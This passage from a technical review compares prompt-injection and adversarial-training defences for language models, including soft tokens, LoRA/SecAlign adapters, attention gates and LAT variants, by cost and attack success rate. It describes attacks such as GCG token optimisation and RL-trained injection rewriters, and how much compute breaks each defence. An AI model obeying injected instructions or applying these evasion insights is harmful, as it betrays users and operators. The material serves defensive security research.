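LoRA saves 112 GB here, so training fits easily on one 80 GB GPU, whereas full fine-tuning of this model does not fit without further tricks. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA requires only slightly more than running it. Once nearly all the weights are frozen, training even fewer parameters saves little more memory, and replacing the adapter with five soft tokens frees only another 0.4 GB.

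Measurements on small adapters support this. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which only one of LoRA's two thin matrices was trainable. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 multiplied the trainable parameters by eight, from 5.2 million to 41.3 million. Peak memory rose by only 11%, from 4.56 to 5.07 GiB, and the time per step by 13%, from 0.246 to 0.278 seconds. The extra memory is about 15 bytes per additional trainable parameter, close to the calculated 16, although the frozen LoRA matrices also grew.

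*Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) introduces a variant of LoRA that generates its adapter from a smaller set of trained numbers. On LLaMA-3-8B at rank 32, the variant had 2.16 million trainable parameters and ordinary LoRA had 18.87 million. Both took 12.2 hours to train, and the variant's peak memory was lower by 223 MB out of about 32,000 MB. At rank 8 it was lower by 1,264 MB, although 3.7 million fewer parameters should save only about 60 MB, so peak memory evidently depends on more than the number of trainable parameters.

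The largest of these is usually activations, the intermediate results kept from the forward pass for the backward pass. They grow with batch size and input length, and can take up more memory than everything in the table's last column. When Wang and colleagues trained 3.6% of the weights of the image classifier ViT-B, peak memory was only 15% lower than when training them all (5.58 GiB instead of 6.55), because activations took up most of it.

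### Timings of LoRA and full fine-tuning

The predicted one-third saving in computation often does not produce a matching saving in time. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), which covers models that recognise human activities, such as walking, from sensor data, LoRA reduced trainable parameters by more than 80% but training time by only about 10%. The paper attributes the small time saving to the time spent running the underlying model, which LoRA does not shorten.

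Ko found LoRA slower than full fine-tuning on three small language models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-xl, with inputs of 512 tokens on an A100, a forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to GPUs being fastest at a few large operations, whereas an adapter adds small ones that have to run in sequence. According to *LoRAFusion* (2025), the adapter's thin matrices need so little arithmetic that most of the extra time is spent moving data to and from memory, and changing the rank from 16 to 32 hardly affects the speed. Ko's figures somewhat exaggerate LoRA's disadvantage because they leave out the optimiser's update, which takes longer when every weight changes.

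The same slowdown appears in adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' tests on an RTX 4090, a training step took 1.12 seconds with full adversarial training, 1.63 seconds with LoRA, and 1.11 seconds with their own method, SAFT. They state that SAFT saves memory but no FLOPs, because the program still computes the gradients for all the weights before discarding most of them.

Training fewer parameters can save a lot of time when memory is scarce. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) describes training on a consumer GPU with 8 GB of memory, where LoRA at rank 16 took 59 minutes and full fine-tuning took 384. The low-rank adapters left room for batches of eight examples without checkpointing. An adapter of rank 896 needed checkpointing and batches of two, and took almost as long as full fine-tuning. Among adapters that fitted comfortably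 in memory, the parameter count had little effect on training time. Rank 256 has 16 times as many trainable parameters as rank 16 but took only 14 minutes longer.

### What an attack adds to each step

Adversarial training also has to find an attack for each example. Each step of the search takes a forward pass and a backward pass to the input, without weight gradients, so it costs about 4N FLOPs per token. With K steps of search before each update, the totals are

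$$W_{\text{full}} \approx 4KN + 6N, \qquad W_{\text{frozen}} \approx 4KN + 4N$$

The attack takes the same amount of computation however many parameters the defence trains, so freezing the model saves 1/(2K + 3) of the work, where K is the number of attack steps. The saving is a third without an attack, a fifth with one step, 5% with eight steps and 1.6% with thirty. Chen and colleagues prepare their injections in advance, so their tokens belong to the case without an attack.

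He and colleagues estimated the FLOPs of four defences, so this arithmetic can be compared with a working system. They started from latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains every weight against an attack that alters the model's internal vectors partway through, rather than altering the text. Their own method, LAT-ReFT, trains a small correction instead. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the vectors at the input and trains a LoRA adapter. R2D2 searches for actual tokens to append to the text and trains every weight.

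The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column shows the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the review. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

| Method | Share of parameters trained | FLOPs per step (trillions) | GCG attack success rate |
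|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 100% | 3,750.4 | 58% |
| LAT | 100% | 167.0 | 2% |
| CAT | 0.56% | 184.5 | 8% |
| LAT-ReFT | 0.0066% | 139.8 | 15% |

R2D2 and LAT train the same number of parameters, but R2D2 takes 22 times as much computation, almost all of it spent searching for attacks. CAT trains less than 1% of the parameters but takes 10% more computation than LAT, because it uses ten attack steps instead of eight and its attack starts at the input, so each backward pass has to cover the whole model.

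Averaged over three models, LAT-ReFT trains 0.0118% of the parameters and reduces FLOPs per step by 29.6% compared with LAT. The saving is 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Pythia-1.4B and 41% on Qwen-2.5-3B. He and colleagues' formulas show where it comes from.

On Llama, a LAT step takes 43.5N FLOPs per token, including 29.5N for the attack. The published total for LAT-ReFT is about 36.4N, which fits the formulas only if the attack still runs on a full-sized model. The saving of about 7N must then come from outside the attack. About 4N, or 9% of LAT's total, is saved by no longer computing gradients for the eight billion weights that LAT-ReFT doesn't train. Dropping a preparatory forward pass that LAT makes saves another 2N, and ending the backward pass at the eighth layer saves the remaining 1N or so.

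Much of the larger savings on the other two models comes from the slimmed-down copy of the classifier that He and colleagues use to generate their attacks. On Pythia, using this copy instead of running LAT-ReFT's attack on the full model reduced FLOPs per step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. On Qwen, the attack also starts at layer 18 of 36 instead of layer 8, as in the LAT baseline, which shortens each backward pass. Either change would save computation even if every weight were trainable.

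He and colleagues also timed two of the models on H200 GPUs, with eight attack steps for every method.

| Model | Method | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 0.652 s | 25.4 GB |
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 0.791 s | 25.3 GB |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT-ReFT | 0.444 s | 11.0 GB |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LAT | 0.647 s | 56.4 GB |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CAT | 0.861 s | 51.2 GB |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LAT-ReFT | 0.565 s | 14.8 GB |

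A LAT-ReFT step took 32% less time than a LAT step on Pythia, in line with the FLOP estimate, but only 13% less on Qwen, where the estimate was 41%. He et al. attribute the gap to fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the GPU and moving data.

The memory savings of 57% and 74% are much larger, but training few parameters does not always bring such savings. CAT trains less than 1% of Pythia's parameters but used 25 GB of memory, as much as LAT. Its weights and optimiser state should need only about 3 GB, so activations and other working data must have filled most of the memory.

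LAT-ReFT was also less robust than LAT on film reviews. GCG succeeded against LAT-ReFT 15% of the time on Llama, compared with 2% against LAT. The figures were 26% and 10% on Qwen, and 33% and 14% on Pythia. An attack that tries random tokens succeeded against LAT-ReFT 38% of the time on Qwen, compared with 6% against LAT. On two other tasks with Pythia, LAT-ReFT was more robust. GCG succeeded against it 8% of the time on spam detection and 52% on a password-checking task, compared with 29% and 88% against LAT. Each rate comes from an attack set of at most 100 examples, so gaps of a few points mean little. He and colleagues add that attacks designed around the position of the correction, or with more computing power, have yet to be tried.

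### Whether fewer parameters need fewer steps

The total computation needed for training also depends on the number of steps. A defence that saves little computation per step could still need little overall if it converged quickly, and Pulfer and colleagues argue this for Robustness Tokens. They test the tokens on DINOv2, a family of image models whose output vectors, or features, serve as input for tasks such as classification. The ten tokens have between 3,840 and 15,360 trainable parameters in total, depending on the size of the model. Training pushes the features of both clean and attacked images towards the original model's features for the clean image.

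The tokens converged in just under 200 steps of eight images each. Each step took 30 gradient computations to create the attacked images and one to update the tokens, so training took about 6,200 in total. Counted per image, that is roughly 50,000, or 4% of what one ordinary pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take. Training the defence therefore took very little computation, 97% of which went into creating the attacked images.

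Pulfer and colleagues then measured classification accuracy on ImageNet under two attacks that change each pixel only slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the step-by-step search common in adversarial training, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without and then with the tokens.

| DINOv2 model | Clean images | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
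|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 31.9% | 0.5% → 29.5% |
| Base | 83.4% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 50.0% | 0.9% → 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% → 84.2% | 0.3% → 62.9% | 1.8% → 60.1% |
| Giant | 85.2% → 85.6% | 0.3% → 63.1% | – |

These results depend on the tokens staying secret. The attacker knows the model's weights but prepares the attack on the model without the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but it is not adaptive, since the attacker ignores the defence. They worry that because the tokens are quick to train, an attacker could imitate them just as quickly, and that an attack on the imitation might work on the original. They respond that the attacker would have to guess the number of tokens, their values and the layers at which they enter, but they leave the question of how much protection this gives to further research.

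It is also unclear whether the small number of parameters caused the fast convergence. Training levelled off in under 200 steps whether Pulfer and colleagues used 1, 10, 20 or 50 tokens, so a fifty-fold change in the number of tokens made no visible difference. A simpler explanation may be that the tokens learn to correct a fixed set of errors, because every attacked image comes from the unchanged original model. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack adapts to the model as it improves.

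Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that training fewer parameters does not generally reduce the number of steps needed. Thinking Machines trained LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on instruction-following and reasoning data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at about the same rate per step. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but later fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning, where each attempt gives the model very little information, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning, but it took no fewer steps.

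On GPT-OSS-20B, with eight H100 GPUs and 64 examples per step, Shilov and colleagues' gates trained for 256 steps and the SecAlign adapter for 768. If each step takes about the same computation for both, the gates used a third as much. But the difference comes from a decision to train the gates for one pass over the data and the adapter for three. The step counts do not show when either defence stopped improving, and the adapter might have done nearly as well after one pass.

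### The case against a single measure of cost

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, argued that no single measure of efficiency is enough to compare models. They found that the ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether they are compared by trainable parameters, FLOPs or speed. The Universal Transformer, for example, reuses the same weights at every layer, so it has few parameters for its quality but still needs a lot of computation. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, has very many parameters but uses only some of them on each token, so it looks poor by parameter count and good by FLOPs and speed.

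They accept that the parameter count helps show whether a model fits in memory, but consider it "unlikely to be useful as a standalone cost indicator". Their examples were models in which every weight is trainable. The objection is stronger for a defence built on a frozen model, because the count then leaves out nearly all the weights that do the computing. The alternatives also have weaknesses. Speed varies with the hardware and software, and FLOP counts exclude the time spent moving data, which can make LoRA slower than full fine-tuning even when it does less arithmetic.

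Dehghani and colleagues also warn against judging a method by how quickly it converges. An optimiser can do more work in each step, so the number of steps means little by itself. Settings that speed up early progress can also lead to a worse final result. In one example, an image classifier on a short training schedule was more accurate early in training than the same classifier on a long schedule, but finished with lower accuracy.

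They reject outright the common claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one with much less training compute, because nobody may have tried to reduce the old method's compute. LAT-ReFT's saving on Llama-3.1-8B is open to this objection. By He and colleagues' formulas, reducing LAT's attack from eight steps to six would lower its compute to about 139 trillion FLOPs per training step, slightly less than LAT-ReFT uses, with all eight billion weights still trainable. The fairer comparison would be between LAT-ReFT's 15% attack success rate and the rate LAT reaches with six attack steps.

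## Comparisons between defences of very different size

Savings in memory or computation are useful only if the defence also stops attacks, so it matters whether training more parameters makes a model more secure. Two studies compare defences that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, on the same models and with largely the same training data, with opposite results. Chen and colleagues found that five soft tokens stopped fewer strong attacks, on average, than a LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues found that attention gates stopped far more strong attacks than an adapter with thousands of times as many trainable parameters.

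### Soft tokens, adapters and whole models

Chen and colleagues defended four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they trained five soft tokens, a LoRA adapter and a fully fine-tuned copy. On Llama3.1-8B these have about 20,000, 27 million and 8 billion trainable parameters. All three used the loss from StruQ, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers:

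$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the model's input, which contains an injection in half of the training examples, and y is a good answer to the user's request. Lowering the loss makes that answer more probable whether or not an injection is present. Chen and colleagues had each undefended model write its own training answers, so that training would not alter its style. They trained every version for one pass over the same 51,000 examples. The learning rate was 0.1 for the tokens, 0.00016 for the adapter and 0.000004 for the whole model. They tuned the tokens' rate themselves and took the other two from earlier work.

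They then ran five benchmarks of static attacks, which are injections written in advance and not adjusted to the defence. In four, the attacker tries to make the model give a different answer, and in the fifth, InjecAgent, to make it call a tool the attacker has chosen. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Test cases | No defence | Soft tokens | LoRA adapter | All weights |
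|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 208 | 74.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| SEP | 9,100 | 79.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| TaskTracker | 31,000 | 27.0% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 55 | 40.5% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| InjecAgent | 1,000 | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Defences of the three sizes perform almost equally well against static attacks. Full fine-tuning trains about 400,000 times as many parameters as the tokens and stops about 13 more attacks out of 31,000 on TaskTracker, the largest benchmark. A second adapter, the same size as the StruQ adapter but trained with a different loss, did worst there, with an attack success rate of 0.51%. The tokens and the StruQ adapter also perform about equally on SEP, where five training runs of the tokens on Llama3.1-8B gave attack success rates from 1.5% to 4.2%.

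Full fine-tuning has a small advantage on SEP for all four models. The tokens' weaker result on InjecAgent comes mostly from Qwen2.5-7B, on which 15.8% of attacks succeeded. Over the other three models, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with the tokens and 1.3% with the adapter.

Defences of different sizes differ more clearly under GCG, the attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens. Chen and colleagues ran it on the 208 AlpacaFarm cases and let the attacker see the values of the soft tokens, so the test was adaptive.

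| Model | No defence | Soft tokens | LoRA adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 28.8% |

On average, the larger defences let fewer attacks succeed. The success rate is about ten percentage points lower with the adapter than with the tokens, and about ten points lower again when the whole model is trained. But only two of the four models follow that order. On Falcon3-7B the tokens withstood more attacks than the adapter, and on Llama3.1-8B the adapter withstood more than full fine-tuning. With 208 cases, these reversals are probably too large to be due to the chance selection of test examples, though a second training run might well have changed them.

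The choice of model also matters more than the choice of defence. The same type of adapter, trained in the same way, let through 4.8% of attacks on Llama3-8B and 73.1% on Falcon3-7B. The success rate is easier to predict from the model than from the parameter count.

Part of full fine-tuning's advantage may come with a loss of utility. Chen and colleagues measured utility as how often a language model preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model. On ordinary AlpacaFarm requests, the average was 29.8% with no defence, 29.7% with the tokens, 29.6% with the StruQ adapter and 28.1% with full fine-tuning. Nearly all of the drop under full fine-tuning comes from Falcon3-7B, which fell from 30.7% to 25.3%. On SEP's requests, the same model fell from 50.5% to 31.3%. The borrowed learning rate may have been too high for it. Full fine-tuning had the best GCG result of the three defences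 on Falcon3-7B, but that result comes from a model whose utility had dropped noticeably.

### The same number of parameters with a different loss

The adapter that let through 0.51% of attacks on TaskTracker used the loss from SecAlign, the defence that Shilov and colleagues later chose as their main rival. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ's loss leaves out half of what a defender wants. It makes the right answer more likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that this does little to make one particular wrong answer less likely. Their loss compares the two directly:

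$$m = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here y_w is the answer to the user's request, y_l is the answer to the injected instruction, and p is the probability that a model assigns to an answer. The margin m is positive when a model assigns y_w a higher probability than y_l. The loss compares the margin of the model in training, m_θ, with that of the original model, m_ref, and falls as m_θ rises relative to m_ref. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss ties the trained model to the original. On Llama-7B, StruQ training lowered the average log-probability of y_l to about −140, and SecAlign training lowered it to about −300.

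SecAlign trains less than 0.5% of the weights, using a LoRA adapter. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues seem to have trained every weight for StruQ, since they introduce LoRA only to offset the extra memory that SecAlign's loss needs. The most successful of three optimised attacks had a success rate against SecAlign of 1% on Mistral-7B and 8% on Llama3-8B, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. If StruQ did train every weight, SecAlign was much more secure with at least 200 times fewer trainable parameters.

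The later results for soft tokens complicate this. In them, only 2.9% of GCG attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded against StruQ with full fine-tuning. Some of the difference from 45% may come from the attacks, because GCG was only one of the three in the earlier test. The training also differed, using answers written by the model itself and one pass over the data instead of three. SecAlign's loss lowered GCG's success rate on Llama3.1-8B from 10.1% to 1.0% but raised it on Falcon3-7B from 73.1% to 81.7%. The adapters were the same size, so the parameter count cannot explain either change.

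### How attention gates work

Shilov and colleagues' gates rely on software around the model to first label every token as trusted text, untrusted text or a formatting mark. The model's own output counts as trusted.

Each attention head then computes a score s_ij for how relevant token j is to token i, exactly as it would without the defence. The gate adds a learned adjustment that depends only on the classes of the two tokens:

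$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log \sigma\!\left(g_{c(i),\,c(j)}\right)$$

c(i) is the class of the token that reads, and c(j) the class of the token that it reads from. The trained number is g, and σ(g) is the resulting gate, which lies between 0 and 1. A head exponentiates its scores before turning them into shares of attention, so adding the logarithm of the gate multiplies the token's weight by the gate itself.

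Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction. Gates of 0.9 on trusted text and 0.1 on untrusted text would change the split to 90% for the request and 10% for the injection. Another head can have different gates and keep attending to the untrusted text, which may contain the facts the user asked for. Ideally, training will close the gates on heads that detect instructions and leave them open on heads that retrieve information.

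Every g starts at 1, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. Training uses SecAlign's loss and nearly the same examples, but changes only the gates. Afterwards, most heads attended less to untrusted text relative to trusted text, and a minority attended more.

Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model detect injections. They had GPT-OSS-20B summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. It flagged 11% of the injections without gates, 28% with only the minority's gates on, and 3.6% with only the majority's on. With the complete defence it flagged 3.1%, so a model with all its gates on resists injections but rarely warns the user about them.

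### Results for the gates

For the main security test, Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models as attackers. Each attacker reworded injections and received a reward when the target obeyed them. It could see the target's responses but not its weights. The researchers trained separate attackers against the undefended model, the SecAlign version and the gated version, and tried each attacker on every version with 100 goals that it had not seen in training. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attacker against each version. GPT-OSS-20B has two rows because its reasoning effort can be adjusted.

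| Target model | No defence | SecAlign adapter | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gates did far better than the adapter in every row, although they have about 2,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-OSS-20B and 7,600 times fewer on Llama-3.3-70B. How much better they did depends on the conditions. For example, the 10% on GPT-OSS-20B rises to 36% when the model reasons less.

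Some of the lead may also come from the attackers' difficulty in learning, since an attacker that never succeeds receives no useful reward and cannot improve. At medium reasoning effort, the attacker trained against the gates on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, and its counterpart on Llama-3.3-70B in none. Both did worse against the gates than attackers trained on SecAlign did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that scarce rewards are the likely reason. At low reasoning effort, the attacker succeeded in 40% of its training attempts and became the strongest against the gates.

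In a second test, the attacker had access to the model's weights and gradients. Shilov and colleagues had another AI model refine the attack specifically against the gates over 50 rounds, then measured how much computation the attack needed to break half of the test cases on GPT-OSS-20B. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks for agents, the attack needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per case against the gates and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the other two versions. On InjecAgent, the figures were 3 × 10¹⁶ and 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶. The gates roughly tripled the computation the attack needed, while SecAlign hardly increased it.

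Having to use three times as much computation is a modest obstacle for a well-funded attacker. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs per case on InjecAgent, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases against the gates, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B, where each attempt takes far more computation, Shilov and colleagues had enough compute for only 20 cases. The attack succeeded in 12 with no defence, 7 with the gates and 6 with SecAlign, and the results for the two defences are too close to rank them.

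The gates' effect on utility depends strongly on the task, as the next table shows for Llama-3.3-70B. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions, which the model answers either directly or after seeing five worked examples in the same message. AgentDyn uses the same kind of simulation as AgentDojo, but with shopping, programming and household tasks.

| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign adapter | Attention gates |
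|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, no worked examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn, attack success rate | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

SecAlign retained the knowledge being tested, but its score fell to 16.1% because it failed to follow the prompt's format and often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. When Shilov and colleagues put each example in a separate turn, the score recovered to 54.0%. SecAlign made similar mistakes in conversations with three unrelated requests, sometimes continuing with an earlier request or treating a new one as material for the old one. In one case it kept giving a recipe for pad thai after the user had moved on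 to two other subjects. The gated model completed nearly all of these requests.

On AgentDyn the positions are reversed. The gates cut the share of completed tasks almost in half, from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. Under attack, the model with gates completed 18.4% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for the undefended model. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe AgentDyn as a test in which the agent must change its plans according to what it reads. Reducing attention to untrusted text may be especially harmful there, because that text contains both the useful facts and the injections. A defence can avoid this harm, since Chen, Peng and colleagues' own adapter left Qwen3.6-27B's score on AgentDyn unchanged at 71.7%.

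ASIDE trains the most parameters of any defence in the study, at 21 billion, and gave the worst results for agents. With ASIDE, GPT-OSS-20B completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks and none of AgentDyn's 60. In most of the AgentDojo failures, the model never called a tool, and sometimes it only wrote that it was about to. The attack success rate was 0% on both benchmarks, but an agent that doesn't act is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

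This failure seems to come from ASIDE's rotation of the untrusted text, or from the way Shilov and colleagues adapted it to a reasoning model. The number of trained weights does not explain it. They also tried ASIDE with LoRA adapters, and those versions completed only 6% to 8% of AgentDojo tasks, while an adapter trained on the same ordinary data without the rotation completed 64%.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

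Shilov and colleagues explain their result by what each defence can learn. Every example used to train the adapter and the gates combines a single user request with accompanying text that contains an injection, and the request always comes before the injection. A model can therefore do well in training by answering the earliest instruction and treating everything later as data. An adapter with hundreds of millions of parameters can learn that shortcut, which would explain SecAlign's mistakes with worked examples and long conversations. Gates can only change how much one class of text reads from another, so they are much less able to learn it. Shilov and colleagues do not consider the failures inevitable and expect more varied training data to reduce them.

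This is a plausible account of the lost utility, but it concerns the type of mechanism more than the number of parameters. In the exam tests, Shilov and colleagues marked the whole prompt as trusted, so the gates between trusted and untrusted text had nothing to act on, and only those involving formatting marks could make a difference. The gated model's design therefore nearly guarantees its good scores. A version with a thousand times as many classes, and therefore many more gates, would disturb an all-trusted prompt no more than this one does. The three-request conversations are better evidence because they contained untrusted text.

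A low parameter count also does not guarantee security. Five soft tokens on Llama3.1-8B have fewer than half as many trainable parameters as the gates on Llama-3.3-70B, but GCG still broke them in a quarter of cases, and in nearly three quarters on Qwen2.5-7B.

The results disagree much less when only attacks of the same kind are compared. Chen and colleagues' strong attack used the model's gradients, and the larger defences did better against it on average. The gates' very large lead comes from tests against attackers without access to gradients. When Shilov and colleagues allowed gradients, the gates multiplied the resources an attacker needed by about three on one model and showed no measurable advantage over SecAlign on the other. Neither group ran the other's attack, so soft tokens might do better or worse than gates against a trained attacker.

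Neither study isolates the effect of size, because the defences differ in several other ways. The gates receive information that the adapter has to work out. SecAlign also marks untrusted text, but the marker comes at the start of the passage, and the model must learn to carry that status forward to every word. A gate applies the label directly to each token, in every head of every layer. The labels come from outside the model and add nothing to the parameter count. If the software labels a malicious page as trusted, the gates do not protect against it.

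For the SecAlign baseline, Shilov and colleagues used an adapter released by other researchers on Llama-3.3-70B but trained their own on GPT-OSS-20B. They trained that adapter for three passes over the data and the gates for one. Their headline results for GPT-OSS-20B use gates trained at the highest of four learning rates. This setting was the most secure but the least useful. With it, the model completed 41.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 55% at the lowest learning rate and 58.3% without a defence.

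Chen and colleagues' design is cleaner because every defence was trained with the same loss, on the same dataset, for one pass. But a soft token, an adapter and a full set of weights affect the model in different places, and only one of the three learning rates was tuned, while the other two were borrowed. The averages are equally consistent with a benefit from training more parameters and with a benefit from changing the weights at every layer instead of only adding to the input.

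### When a comparison by parameter count is fair

Comparing the sizes of two defences is useful only if both have faced equally strong attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues demonstrate this with two adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, both with about 141 million trainable parameters. One followed the SecAlign recipe. The other trained on much stronger injections and used a modified loss, which no longer ties the defended model to the undefended model's responses to injections. Static attacks on SEP succeeded 1.8% of the time against SecAlign and 1.4% against the newer version. Three adaptive attacks succeeded on average 89.6% of the time against SecAlign and 10.5% against the newer version. The adapters had almost the same utility, averaging 47.3% and 47.5% on six benchmarks.

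The two defences would have looked equally secure if tested only with static attacks. Stronger training attacks alone reduced the average attack success rate from 89.6% to 28.2%, and the new loss reduced it to 10.5%, with no additional trainable parameters. The improvement did take extra computation, and the full recipe needed 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

Attacks on two defences are equally strong only if they have the same compute budget. An attack success rate describes a defence at one level of effort, and the gap between two defences can close as the attacker uses more compute. In the gradient-based test on InjecAgent, 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs were enough to break half of the gated cases, and about three times as much compute broke 90% of them. Reporting the whole curve of success rate against compute, as Shilov and colleagues do, avoids the need to choose a single budget.

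A fair comparison requires the attacker to have comparable knowledge of each defence. Shilov and colleagues also ran the original attack, without the refinements aimed at the gates, on the same AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 71% of cases against SecAlign and 55% against the undefended model, which would suggest that SecAlign had made the model more vulnerable. The refined attack succeeded in about 83% of cases against both. An attack can happen to suit one defence, and adapting it to every defence under test, ideally with equal effort, reduces that bias. Shilov and colleagues refined theirs only against the gates, which makes the gates' lead under the refined attack more convincing.

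Finally, the defended models should be equally useful, and an attack success rate can hide differences in usefulness. SecAlign's developers reported a rate of 0.5% for their 70-billion-parameter model on InjecAgent. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced that set-up on 100 cases, between 90% and 95% of the outputs were invalid, mostly because the model repeated an earlier tool call without taking a further step. The scoring counted every invalid output as a failed attack. Shilov and colleagues' own trained-attacker test has a milder version of this weakness, since it also counts a response with no tool call as a failed attack.

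One way to match utility is to train each defence at several learning rates and compare versions that are equally secure or equally useful. Shilov and colleagues' results on GPT-OSS-20B make this comparison possible for static attacks.

| Benchmark | Defence | Trainable parameters | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | SecAlign adapter | 38 million | 2.2% | 56.6% |
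| AgentDojo | Attention gates | 18,432 | 2.1% | 64.8% |
| AgentDyn | SecAlign adapter | 38 million | 4.6% | 46.8% |
| AgentDyn | Attention gates | 18,432 | 3.9% | 45.9% |

At nearly equal security, the gates complete eight percentage points more of the AgentDojo tasks than the adapter, and the two defences are level on AgentDyn. The adapter has 2,000 times as many trainable parameters but does no better on either benchmark. The gates are also level with or ahead of the adapter on two further benchmarks, one for email and one for web browsing. These are the best-matched comparisons in either study, although the attacks are static and the defences differ in mechanism as well as size.

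## Experiments that vary the trainable part within one method

Ablations change one setting of a method and keep the rest fixed, so they come closer to isolating the effect of the parameter count than comparisons between different defences do. In published ablations of defences, the number of trained parameters sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. Changing the parameters' location, initial values or training objective while keeping their number fixed can have a larger effect than changing the number.

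### How many soft tokens are enough

Chen and colleagues trained one, five and twenty soft tokens on each of their four models. The table gives the success rates of static attacks on AlpacaFarm's 208 cases.

| Model | Numbers per token | No defence | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4,096 | 51.44% | 0.96% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4,096 | 69.23% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0% |
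| Falcon3-7B | 3,072 | 84.62% | 70.19% | 4.81% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 93.27% | 38.94% | 0.96% | 2.88% |

On the two Llama models, only one or two of 208 attacks succeed against a single token, so adding more tokens can improve the result very little. On Falcon3-7B, a single token barely helps, and five are needed to bring the attack success rate below 5%. All four models have 7 or 8 billion weights, so size does not explain the difference. The sweep used only static attacks. GCG succeeded against five tokens in between a quarter and three quarters of cases, and twenty tokens might have resisted it better.

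The twenty-token runs used a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate in the other runs. Chen and colleagues varied the rate separately on Llama3.1-8B, with these attack success rates:

| Learning rate | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.63% | 23.56% | 22.60% |
| 0.1 | 0.48% | 0.48% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 11.06% | 3.37% | 0% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, twenty tokens are less secure than one, while at 0.01 a single token gives no protection. Varying the number of tokens at one fixed learning rate therefore partly measures how well that rate suits each number. Similarly, Falcon3-7B's 70.19% may mean that 3,072 trainable parameters are too few, or that a learning rate chosen on another model did not suit it.

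### Position, objective and starting values

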